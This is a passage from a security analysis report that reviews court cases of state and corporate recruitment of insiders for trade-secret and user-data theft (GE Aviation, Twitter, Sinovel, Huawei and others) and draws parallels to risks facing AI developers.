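The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. At the FBI's direction, he told Chen and Xu that he would like another exchange, but that GE was sending him to Europe in the spring and he could not get to China.

Xu offered to come to Europe instead, and asked for more. He asked Zheng to bring his work computer, saying that files he had already received contained "pretty good stuff". He also asked Zheng to copy the files onto a portable drive before travelling. Prosecutors said this was a backup in case Xu could not get into the computer. When Zheng insisted on Belgium, Xu proposed a coffee shop, where other GE employees would be less likely to see them.

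Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, a stack of blank memory cards and a card reader. The two men had four phones between them. Somebody wiped one remotely soon after the arrest, but the others held messages about Xu's work and his attempts to get secrets from foreign companies. Agents also recovered photographs of Zheng and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten page with a diagram and detailed questions about the fan blade.

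Everything Zheng did after November 2017 was for the FBI, so the later messages, like the Taxol sting, are mainly evidence about the buyer. The first trip shows more about insiders because the FBI was not yet directing him. A free trip and a flattering invitation were enough to get a specialist to copy restricted files and hide the visit from his employer.

According to the Justice Department, Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. At the trial in Cincinnati, James Olson, a former CIA head of counterintelligence, told the jury about the "recruitment cycle", the steps any intelligence service takes to win over a source. He said Xu's handling of Zheng was consistent with it. The jury convicted Xu on all four counts, two of conspiracy involving several aviation companies and two of attempt involving GE.

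In November 2022 the trial judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. To set the sentencing range, the judge had to estimate the loss Xu intended to cause, and put it at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1 per cent of the market for one year. The appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence in August 2024.

Xu served about a third of his sentence. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024, according to Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39*. In *Executive Grant of Clemency*, Biden (2024) noted that Xu had been in custody since 1 April 2018 and declared that it was in the national interest for him not to serve the whole term. The clemency was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange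 deal*. A long sentence may deter an intelligence officer less if he can expect his government to bargain for his return.

### Xu's other targets

Zheng was one of Xu's many targets. Davis lists others at Honeywell, Boeing, Stork Fokker and the French engine maker Safran, and says that Xu generally chose people with connections to China.

US prosecutors allege that the same provincial service also had help inside a French aerospace firm's office in Suzhou, Jiangsu. An indictment unsealed in October 2018 names two of Xu's colleagues, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, along with a group of hackers and two of the firm's Chinese employees. One employee, Tian Xi, allegedly infected a company computer in January 2014 with malware supplied by an intelligence officer. The other, Gu Gen, managed the office's computer systems and security. When foreign police told the company about the infection, Gu allegedly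 warned the service.

Those are allegations. The jury in Cincinnati heard evidence about hacking at Safran, but the verdict does not establish what happened there. The jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed and that some member had acted on it, but they did not have to agree on which act.

If the indictment is right, neither employee needed access to an engine design. One needed access to a computer, and the other needed to know what the security team was hearing. A support worker at an AI developer could likewise be useful to hackers without having access to model weights. Location also matters, because a Chinese service can approach staff in its own province without a visa or a cover story that has to hold up abroad, and it can put pressure on them that it could not easily apply in California.

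Ji Chaoqun worked at an earlier stage of recruitment, gathering biographical information on people the service might recruit, including engineers and scientists in the United States. He had come to Chicago to study electrical engineering, and prosecutors said Xu was among the officers who directed him. He bought background reports on eight people from commercial websites and sent them to China. In September 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent and of lying to the US Army, whose reserve he had joined. He was sentenced to eight years in prison and freed in the same exchange as Xu.

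Ji's conviction does not imply that the eight people did anything wrong, or even knew about him. His work shows how little it takes to draw up a list of potential recruits. Many AI researchers make this even easier by publishing their employer, speciality, education and co-authors.

### Approaches by the thousand

Security services have reported far more online approaches than there have been prosecutions. Germany's domestic intelligence service said in December 2017 that Chinese agents had used fake LinkedIn profiles to contact more than 10,000 Germans. In April 2021 MI5, its British counterpart, said that at least 10,000 people in Britain had been approached over five years through fake profiles linked to hostile states. By October 2023 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, was saying that Chinese agents alone had approached more than 20,000 people online.

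These figures count contacts, and most contacts probably lead nowhere. Zheng had to answer the message, agree to travel, conceal the trip and take the money before he was of any use to Xu, and he could have stopped at any step. Many of the people in the totals work in government or politics and have no technology to pass on. The services have not published how many people replied or how many passed on a secret. Their counts also come from warnings meant to make people careful.

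Even so, the totals matter, because each approach takes so little effort. If one person in a thousand went on to help, to take an invented rate, 20,000 approaches would yield twenty sources. A service that can write to everyone on a developer's research staff does not need a high success rate.

### An office tour at Twitter

The Saudi case began with a normal business relationship. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half the company's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Letitia Wu (2019) writes that in the spring of 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Abouammo for help with a broadcaster's account. A business council then asked him to arrange a tour of the San Francisco office for some Saudi entrepreneurs.

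One of the visitors, on 13 June, was Bader Binasaker, who ran MiSK, the charitable foundation of Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In an opinion included in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Judge Bress, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calls Binasaker the prince's "right-hand-man". The prince's father became king the following January. Binasaker first asked Abouammo to get the prince's account verified, meaning that Twitter would mark it as genuine. Passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

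The two men met again in London in December 2014. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000, and they discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed account that published claims of corruption in the royal family. About a week later Abouammo looked the account up in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address. He did so on six more days over the following ten weeks.

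Binasaker sent Abouammo a dossier on the account in January 2015. In February, he wired $100,000 to a bank account in Lebanon that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 followed, in July 2015 and January 2016.

Abouammo had already resigned from Twitter in May 2015. He later told the FBI that one reason was "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts, but he stayed in touch with them after leaving. When Binasaker apologised that the July payment was late, Abouammo asked whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter. He also kept pressing former colleagues to verify Saudi officials' accounts.

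### The second recruit

Abouammo's most valuable service may have been introducing Ali Alzabarah to Binasaker. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was a site reliability engineer at Twitter, where he helped keep the platform running. He wanted a job in Saudi Arabia. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal (Rule 29)* (2022), the trial judge, Edward Chen, recounted evidence that Abouammo knew this and made the introduction. The order also records that Alzabarah could see more user data than Abouammo could.

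Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, was the go-between. He called Alzabarah in February 2015, and three days later Alzabarah sent him a CV and had dinner with him. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours to meet Binasaker, who was visiting with an official Saudi delegation. On 21 May Alzabarah looked up @mujtahidd for the first time.

Wu alleges that Alzabarah viewed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests about 33 of the accounts. US law lets a company answer such requests voluntarily if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

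On 29 May Alzabarah looked at two accounts between calls with Binasaker. Later that day the Saudi government sent emergency requests about both accounts to Twitter, which granted them. Alzabarah may have been helping the government decide which requests to make.

The best evidence that data reached Binasaker dates from 6 June. Around midday in California, Alzabarah looked up four accounts. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note in his email account describing the same four users. The note listed one user's last login as 16:57 Greenwich time that day. Twitter's answer to an official Saudi request about that user came before the login, so it could not have included that time.

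Wu describes no payment to Alzabarah, but Alzabarah's private notes suggest that he hoped for one. He wondered whether he could claim a reward that the Saudi government had advertised for information about terrorism, and he complained that others had taken the credit for his work. He also wanted help with a problem concerning his father, and "a permanent position" to secure his family's future. The prospect of status among powerful people at home seems to have been a large part of what kept him involved.

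Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted looking at the data and said he had been curious. The company took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. That evening, while FBI agents watched, a friend drove him around the neighbourhood and telephoned Binasaker. Binasaker, the friend and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles then exchanged calls. Alzabarah left the country with his wife and daughter the next morning and resigned by email from the plane. Within a month he was working for Binasaker's foundation, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media. He has not stood trial, so the account of his part comes from the complaint and the evidence at Abouammo's trial.

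### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged Abouammo under § 951 of the criminal code, which forbids acting in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The offence need not involve a trade secret. Unlike economic espionage, it requires an agreement to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, so a conviction is a finding that a state was involved.

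In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on that count and five others: conspiracy, fraud, two counts of money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him of five other fraud counts. Chen's order acknowledged that no direct evidence showed Abouammo had sent Binasaker what he looked up. The two men had used WhatsApp, and investigators never recovered the messages, so the jury had to infer delivery from the fact that lookups and money followed requests. Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison, below the advisory range of 70 to 87, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

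On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker held no government post and so was not a foreign official. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld all the convictions. Bress wrote that, whatever Binasaker's exact position, the evidence that Abouammo had agreed to act under Saudi Arabia's direction was "sufficient, if not overwhelming". He added that a jury could reasonably have considered Binasaker an official. Binasaker had described himself as one on a visa application. But the court vacated Abouammo's sentence and sent the case back for resentencing.

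The Supreme Court then took the case, No. 25-5146, but limited its review to the first question in Abouammo's petition, which was where prosecutors could try him for falsifying a record (docket entry, *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner v. United States*, 2025). When FBI agents visited his house in Seattle in 2018, Abouammo went upstairs, forged an invoice to explain one of the payments and emailed it to them. Prosecutors tried him for this in San Francisco, where the investigation was based. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), decided on 11 June, Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that the trial on that count should have been in Seattle, because the forgery happened there.

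The ruling reversed the judgment on the invoice but did not change the finding that he acted as a Saudi agent. Unlike in Ding's case, the courts did not throw out the link to a foreign state.

### How far the precedent reaches

This case comes closest to showing a state recruiting inside a Silicon Valley technology company. Binasaker, representing the Saudi government, won over two Twitter employees in less than a year, and a jury found that one of them was working for that government. He met Abouammo because Twitter wanted Saudi users and employed someone to help prominent Saudis, so he did not need to plant anyone or break in. AI developers that seek foreign governments as customers or investors will have staff in similar positions.

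User data is much easier to steal than technology. An insider can read a phone number or an email address off a screen and send it in a short message, and a police force looking for an anonymous critic can use it without help from engineers. Zheng's fan-blade files were useful only to people who could build engines, which is why Xu brought specialists to the meetings. Model weights are harder to move than either because the files are very large, and a partial copy may be of little use.

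Neither Abouammo nor Alzabarah needed private user data for his work at Twitter, but both could see it in Profile Viewer. Wu reports that Twitter tightened its controls after December 2015. Peiter Zatko, its head of security from 2020 to 2022, nevertheless alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half of its 10,000 employees could reach live systems and user data, and that foreign agents were on its payroll. Abouammo cited the complaint when he asked for a new trial, which Chen refused. An AI developer that restricts its weights to a small group would be a harder target than Twitter was. But it also holds records of users' conversations with its models, which, like Twitter's user data, could interest any government that pursues its critics abroad.

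### Common features

Three people in these cases had authorised access and can be compared step by step. Most deliveries are undocumented, so the last row shows the time to the first unauthorised download or lookup.

| | David Zheng, GE Aviation | Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Ali Alzabarah, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | LinkedIn message, March 2017 | Office tour, June 2014 | Telephone call, February 2015 |
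| Cover story | University lecture | Help for prominent Saudi users | Career contacts at home |
| Payment | $3,500, including travel | Watch and $300,000 | None alleged; later a job |
| Time to first unauthorised act | About two months | Six months | Three months |

Each approach gave the employee a respectable reason to reply. Zheng could tell himself that he was giving a lecture, and Abouammo that he was serving an important client. At Twitter, the improper lookups began only about a week after each man met Binasaker in person, which suggests that the earlier months of favours and introductions had already largely persuaded them.

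The sums vary too much to suggest a going rate. Zheng received $3,500 for a lecture, and Xu brought $7,000 to Belgium to pay for the files. Even the $300,000 Abouammo received is a small sum for a government, and Alzabarah apparently did far more than Abouammo in the hope of getting a position.

All three had family or professional ties to the region the approach came from, which gave the recruiter an opening, but such ties do not predict who will accept. Abouammo was American, and the nationality of the Saudi citizen later charged at OpenAI is not evidence that the Saudi state directed anything there.

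These operations are public because they failed, and the people involved made themselves easier to catch. Xu left China, carrying his phones, to meet a source whom the FBI controlled. Binasaker paid by bank transfer, and Alzabarah opened thousands of records in a day in a system that logged his searches. An officer who met sources only in his own country, paid in cash and asked for one document at a time might never have appeared in a court file, and the cases cannot show how many such officers there are.

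## US cases in which a company was the customer

A company that wants a rival's technology can openly offer the rival's engineer a job, whereas an intelligence officer has to disguise the first approach. Hiring from competitors is lawful and common, so the engineer can take the offer seriously without feeling like a spy. In most US prosecutions of this kind, the customer was Chinese, but the evidence that a government was behind the customer varies widely.

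| Customer or new employer | Technology | Result | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | Wind-turbine software | Company convicted, 2018 | Partly state-owned; not an issue for the jury |
| Hytera | Digital radios | Company pleaded guilty, 2025 | Not part of the offence |
| CBMI | Foam floats for deep-sea drilling | Its co-founder convicted, 2019 | Government-sponsored parent; the verdict did not depend on it |
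| Kunshan GuoLi | X-ray tubes | Engineer convicted, 2026 | Not part of the offences |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment | Company convicted on 10 of 12 counts, 2026 | Not part of the theft count |
| Weihai Jinhong | Drink-can coatings | Chemist convicted, 2021 | Proved |
| Pangang | White pigment | Supplier convicted, 2014; charges against Pangang dropped, 2026 | Proved against the supplier only |
| Uber | Self-driving cars | Engineer pleaded guilty, 2020 | None |

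### How Sinovel hired Dejan Karabasevic

Sinovel, a wind-turbine manufacturer in Beijing, was the largest customer of American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company whose electronics and software control turbines. By 2010 Sinovel faced the expense of new software for thousands of its turbines, because upcoming Chinese rules would require them to keep running through brief dips in the grid's voltage. Turbine prices were also falling steeply, while Sinovel's contracts kept AMSC's prices steady. Riley and Vance (2012), in *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*, report that AMSC's products rose from 12 per cent of a turbine's cost in 2008 to 18 per cent in 2011.

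AMSC expected someone to try to copy its work. Daniel McGahn, who built up its business in China and later became chief executive, interviewed 400 people to fill the first 30 jobs there. He had the most sensitive components made in the United States, and kept the control system's source code, the readable form of a program that engineers can modify, on an Austrian server with no internet connection. Sinovel still obtained and decrypted an earlier version of the software, so AMSC added encryption and a time limit, according to Recharge's *How I caught China's Sinovel stealing US trade secrets*, an article by Josh Mayers, the FBI agent who ran the investigation. Those measures made the software harder to copy from outside, which made an employee with access to the source code more valuable.

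Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer, headed the automation department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He had lived alongside Sinovel's engineers at remote wind farms in China, where Sinovel's chief, Han Junliang, noticed how hard he worked for the customer. He was also unhappy, which IPWatchdog (2018) attributes partly to a recent demotion from the design group. He wrote in a Skype message that he felt "like a loser" and that the people laughing at him would stop when he left. Prosecutors later used the message in court, according to GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018).

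Sinovel recruited Karabasevic over several months. In December 2010 he sent Sinovel his AMSC contract to review, and by January Sinovel was looking for an apartment for him in Beijing. Han signed a six-year contract worth $1.7 million, about $280,000 a year. Fox Business' *Federal judge fines Chinese wind turbine maker $1.5 million* dates the offer to a few days before Karabasevic took the code. IPWatchdog reports lower terms of $1 million over five years, and an advance of only €15,000.

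The contract roughly doubled his pay. It also made him appear to work part of the time for a different company, a turbine blade maker, according to CleanTechies' *Wind turbine case not so civil*, a patent lawyer's summary of the indictment. McGahn said that the pay was more than Sinovel's executives earned, and that nobody would pay a consultant so much. The false employer seems to confirm McGahn's reading, since an ordinary hire would not need one.

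On 7 March 2011, Karabasevic downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt, Austria. He gave notice at the end of the month, and AMSC let him keep his email account so he could help while it looked for a replacement. On 31 March, Sinovel refused a shipment of AMSC components worth $70 million.

In May Karabasevic spent five days adapting the code in the Beijing apartment, then went to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it. A Sinovel employee allegedly told him that the successful test was "all because of you". This was probably close to the truth, because Sinovel needed software that would run on its existing turbines and Karabasevic could write it as well as supply the source code. A buyer of an AI developer's training code might also want both the code and someone who can adapt it.

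AMSC found out by accident. In June three of its technicians climbed a turbine in the Gobi Desert because it had not shut down on command at the end of a software trial. They copied the turbine's software and sent it to Klagenfurt, where colleagues recognised an altered version of AMSC's code. Logs showed that somebody had loaded the altered version on 2 and 10 June. Of the company's three suspects, only Karabasevic had been in China on both dates. Investigators then recovered hundreds of messages from his laptop, including an email with the source code attached, and found the contract in a locked closet in the apartment.

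Karabasevic confessed and pleaded guilty in Austria. Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case* reports a sentence of three years in prison and a $270,000 payment to AMSC, while Riley and Vance report one year in jail and two on probation. Both accounts would fit a three-year sentence with two years suspended.

American prosecutors charged Karabasevic, two Sinovel managers and the company in June 2013. The three men were in Serbia and China, so only Sinovel stood trial. The company argued that there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, and that AMSC had protected the code poorly. In January 2018, after an 11-day trial in Wisconsin, the jury took less than half a day to convict Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud.

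The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the fine was $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution. AMSC had cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. According to the department's earlier *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, Sinovel had owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracts to buy over $700 million more. The $1.7 million for an insider was very little compared with those sums, and Sinovel had promised most of it for later years.

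Sinovel had several ties to the Chinese state. Mayers puts the state's holding at 18 per cent. Han had spent 17 years at a state-owned manufacturer that became one of Sinovel's main shareholders, and another investor was a fund co-founded by the premier's son. When AMSC complained in China, the Beijing police declined to open a criminal case. But US prosecutors charged ordinary trade secret theft, so the jury did not have to consider whether the state was involved. Sinovel's wish to avoid a very large bill is enough to explain the recruitment without state involvement.

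### Hiring for what the recruit can get

Sinovel relied on one engineer, Karabasevic, while Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, recruited more widely from its American rival Motorola Solutions. From 2006 it hired Motorola employees and directed them to take secrets, including source code, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Hytera sold products based on the material until 2020. It pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and the judge found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits. Prosecutors also charged seven Hytera employees. One has pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, and the other six face arrest warrants.

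The trial of Shan Shi, an engineer in Houston, shows such hiring in more detail because one of the recruits testified. Shi wanted to make the foam modules that hold up the miles of steel pipe between a drilling ship and the seabed. In 2012 only four major companies in the world made them, and none was Chinese. *United States of America v. Shan Shi* (Wilkins, 2021), the appeals court's opinion, recounts that the Chinese government sponsored a company called CBMF to develop the technology, partly with military uses in mind. In 2014 CBMF and Shi set up a Houston subsidiary, CBMI.

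Shi first talked to Cuming, one of the four manufacturers, about a joint venture, but it would have cost $6 million and left the formulas with Cuming. He then interviewed Sam Ogoe, who had left another of the four, Trelleborg, two years earlier. Ogoe said he had friends there who could supply data, and Shi hired him. At the trial, defence counsel suggested that Ogoe had concealed where his information came from. Ogoe replied that he had been hired to get it: "That's why they went after me at LinkedIn."

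Ogoe no longer had access to Trelleborg's files, so he asked two friends who did. They gave him a chart of specifications, test results and a testing procedure. One of the friends, Uka Uche, testified that he knew he was not supposed to share the data. Ogoe removed the Trelleborg logos from two documents because Shi meant to show those documents outside the company.

Shi nearly passed over his second recruit, Gang Liu, who had no doctorate. Trelleborg had laid Liu off in February 2015 after about a year. Shi was enthusiastic after the interview and mentioned to a colleague that Liu had kept some technical data. On his third day at work, Liu sent Shi a chart of Trelleborg's formulations. Shi had seen Liu's confidentiality agreement with Trelleborg, and he had his colleague draft a similar one to protect CBMI.

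FBI agents arrested Shi and Liu in 2017 at a sales meeting with people the two believed represented the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Liu fled before the trial. The jury convicted Shi of conspiring to steal trade secrets, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2021. The court described the sponsorship of CBMF as part of the background, but the jury did not have to find that it occurred to convict Shi.

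An AI developer would have difficulty defending against this kind of recruitment. It can revoke a researcher's access when they resign, but the researcher still has friends inside. The scheme depended on an insider, Uche, who seems to have been a fairly typical colleague asked for a favour by somebody he knew.

In 2017 Philips was preparing to close a plant in Aurora, Illinois, that developed X-ray tubes for CT scanners, which gave the Chinese company Kunshan GuoLi an opportunity to obtain the technology. Chih-Yee Jen, an engineer at the plant, and the company's vice-president, Xiaoqin Du, discussed creating an American subsidiary that would compete with Philips. While still employed at Philips, Jen copied technology from internal databases, shared confidential documents with Kunshan GuoLi and recruited colleagues, according to AuntMinnie's *Former Philips engineer convicted of x-ray trade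 secret theft*.

In August 2026 a federal jury in Chicago convicted Jen, 71, of conspiracy and of possessing or trying to possess stolen trade secrets. Two fellow engineers, Fince Tendian and Vladimir Nevtonenko, had pleaded guilty before the trial. None of these convictions required evidence that a foreign government was involved. Jen is due to be sentenced on 5 January 2027, the Daily Herald reports.

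It is unclear who made the first approach. AuntMinnie reports that Jen started the conversation, but Peoples Gazette (2026) reports that Kunshan GuoLi and Du did. The Department of Justice said when it announced the indictment that the company and Du had recruited all three engineers. The difference matters for judging how active the buyer was. Either way, Philips had told a group of specialists that their jobs were ending, and a competitor was offering them the same work in the same town.

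### Huawei's conviction

On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the telecoms company Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions were for conspiring to steal trade secrets, commit wire and bank fraud, violate US sanctions and launder money, and for several counts of fraud (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*). After an 11-week trial and four days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the lead charge, and of conspiring to obstruct justice.

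The alleged thefts went back more than two decades, and many did not require recruiting anyone inside the victim company. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, describe routers sold with a competitor's source code and a man who slipped into a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show to photograph circuits. In another episode, a Huawei worker removed the arm of a phone-testing robot from a laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it. Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, identifies the laboratory as T-Mobile's. Huawei supplied phones to T-Mobile, and its engineers had permission to use the robot, which made them insiders there. Suppliers' and contractors' staff can have similar access at an AI developer.

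Prosecutors also accused Huawei of recruiting other companies' employees and directing them to take their employers' technology. In the expanded New York charges of 2020, they said that Huawei had run a formal bonus programme for employees who obtained confidential information from competitors. They had made the same claim a year earlier in a separate Seattle case over the T-Mobile robot. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Charges Huawei Technologies with Theft of Trade Secrets, Fraud, and More* (2019) summarises the ten-count indictment of two Huawei affiliates in that case. Prosecutors there said that Huawei made the offer in July 2013, that staff could send information to an encrypted email address, and that the size of a bonus depended on the information's value.

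A standing bonus would differ from Sinovel's method of recruitment because managers would not have to choose a target or approach anybody. Thousands of employees would have a reason to look for secrets among their own contacts. But the verdict does not settle whether Huawei ran such a scheme as a matter of policy, and the jurors rejected the charge that came closest to alleging that theft was the company's way of doing business.

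Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called the two acquittals a vindication. He had told the jury that prosecutors were building a grand conspiracy out of isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees, and that much of the allegedly stolen material was public. The jury still convicted Huawei on the theft count. Huawei says it will appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and penalties could reach billions of dollars. No individual stood trial, and the theft conviction did not require jurors to decide whether Huawei had acted for the Chinese government.

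### Talent programmes and state-owned customers

Xiaorong You's case shows what prosecutors need to prove a benefit to a state as well as a theft. She was a chemist who worked for Coca-Cola in Atlanta and then for Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. Both jobs gave her access to formulas for drink-can linings made without the chemical bisphenol A. The formulas belonged to several coating manufacturers, which had spent nearly $120 million developing them. She took the formulas to start a coatings business in China with the company Weihai Jinhong.

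According to prosecutors, You and a manager at the Chinese company agreed that she would bring the technology, the company would manufacture the coatings, and the manager would help her win an award from the Thousand Talents programme, which had also selected Xiaoqing Zheng of GE. The award made the theft more attractive to her because it offered both money and standing in China. It also involved the Chinese government in what would otherwise have been a private deal.

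In April 2021 a jury in Tennessee convicted You of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets. The evidence of benefit to the Chinese state was mostly that she and Weihai Jinhong had sought and received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants for the new business. Prosecutors argued that she meant to benefit the national government, Shandong province and the city of Weihai as well as her partner. The judge sentenced her to 14 years. In 2023 an appeals court upheld all the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because of how the judge had calculated the loss.

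Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme long after he had begun copying files, whereas You's dealings with the state were part of the plan from early on. The typical programme offers to pay for expertise from abroad and leaves applicants to work out what would impress the judges, without asking for specific secrets. Many scientists apply without stealing anything.

Stealing secrets for a company can also benefit a foreign state if the state owns the company. Walter Liew, a California businessman, hired former DuPont engineers and sold DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to companies in the Pangang group. In 2014 a San Francisco jury convicted Liew, his company and one of the engineers of economic espionage and other crimes. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Sell Trade Secrets* describes a long-running effort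 to obtain secrets for companies that the Chinese government controlled. Liew received a 15-year sentence.

Yet prosecutors never convicted the buyers. They dropped the case against Pangang days into a trial that, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*, was to last a month. The 2014 verdict did not establish Pangang's guilt, because a jury would still have had to decide what Pangang itself knew and intended. A buyer can argue that it believed the consultant it paid was entitled to sell the technology. Prosecutors had also failed to convict Fujian Jinhua, the state-backed chipmaker accused of conspiring to steal designs from Micron.

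A jury found beyond reasonable doubt that Liew stole for the benefit of state-controlled companies, but no court has found that those companies asked him to steal. The conviction shows that an American middleman could find former insiders willing to help and a state-owned customer willing to pay.

### Levandowski, Google and Uber

American companies constantly recruit from one another, and the best-known theft to result involved no foreign party. Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars from 2009 to 2016. As he prepared to leave, he downloaded thousands of files to his laptop. They amounted to 9.7 gigabytes of designs, diagrams and test documents, according to CTech's *Apple's lawsuit puts OpenAI's AI hardware dream under scrutiny*. He started his own company, and Uber bought it within months.

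Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one count, over a single document: a weekly progress report on the project's goals and problems. He admitted that he took it to benefit himself and Uber, and that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Judge William Alsup, who called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. At the end of his first term, President Trump pardoned Levandowski.

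Levandowski's sentence, for taking files to a competitor in the same US state, was one and a half times as long as Ding's. His plea shows that the prospect of a sale to a rival can be enough to motivate a theft, and that someone near the top of a project can take a large part of its written record in a few days. It does not establish that Uber asked for the files. Treating cases with a Chinese buyer as evidence of a state campaign requires accounting for how often the same kind of theft happens without such a campaign.

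Different companies are now involved, but the practice may have changed little. In 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired more than 400 Apple employees, asked candidates to bring components to job interviews and handed out a checklist for evading Apple's security staff. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and no court has ruled on the claims. If Apple is right, at least one AI developer already has experience recruiting insiders.

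### What the recruiters offered

The known offers were modest, and pay at AI developers has since risen far above them. Sinovel offered about $280,000 a year, and Rongshu offered Ding about $178,000 plus a bonus and shares. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research-engineering jobs at base salaries of $300,000 or more, before shares. That June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

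A company in Sinovel's position could not outbid Meta for a leading researcher, but it might not have to, because the engineers who maintain a developer's servers or training code are not all paid as much. Paying an engineer double a $300,000 salary for six years would cost $3.6 million, about twice what Sinovel promised Karabasevic. Even several such contracts would cost a state, or a company with state money behind it, much less than training a large model.

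High pay probably deters some employees because they have more to lose, but it didn't stop Levandowski, whom Google had paid roughly $120 million before he left with its files. Money seems to have been only part of the attraction in the other cases. Karabasevic felt humiliated, Trelleborg had laid Liu off, and Jen's plant was about to close. A recruiter looking for an insider at an AI developer might do better to watch for cancelled projects or redundancies than to compete on salary.

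## Chip engineers prosecuted in Taiwan and South Korea

For more than a decade, Chinese companies have been hiring engineers from chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, often several from the same department. Most of the American cases concern one employee or a handful, but the Asian courts have dealt with whole development teams. In the largest Asian case, the new employer then mass-produced the product. The Asian cases are the best available evidence of what a well-funded rival can gain by hiring many of a target's staff.

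The companies that lost technology are among the most important suppliers to the AI industry. South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures processors that other firms design, including most of those that train large AI models.

### Laws that list the technology

Both governments publish lists of technologies whose theft carries heavier penalties than ordinary theft of trade secrets. Taiwan's list of "national core key technologies" includes methods of making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Nanometre figures label generations of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer. South Korea's "national core technologies" include advanced DRAM.

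| Offence | Prison term | Maximum fine | Must a foreign state be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, National Security Act: taking a listed secret for a foreign state, mainland China or a body that either controls | 5 to 12 years | NT$100 million (about $3 million) | Yes |
| Taiwan, National Security Act: taking a listed secret to use it abroad | 3 to 10 years | NT$50 million | No |
| South Korea, industrial technology law: leaking a national core technology abroad | At least 3 years | 6.5 billion won (about $4.4 million) | No |
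| South Korea, criminal code: spying for a foreign state | At least 3 years | None stated | Yes |

Taiwan added its two offences in 2022. South Korea raised its fine in July 2025 and changed what prosecutors must prove. They once had to show that offenders intended the technology to be used abroad, but now need to show only that offenders knew it would be. Acts committed before these changes fall under the older, lighter rules.

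South Korea's espionage offence previously covered only spying for enemy states, which in practice meant North Korea. Since 13 September 2026 it has also covered passing state secrets at the direction of another foreign state or in concert with it. But 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*, a newspaper column on the change, points out that the new text mentions neither national core technologies nor foreign companies. A bill before the National Assembly would add both. For now, most Korean convictions, like American ones for plain theft, do not establish whether a government was behind the customer.

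### How CXMT hired from Samsung

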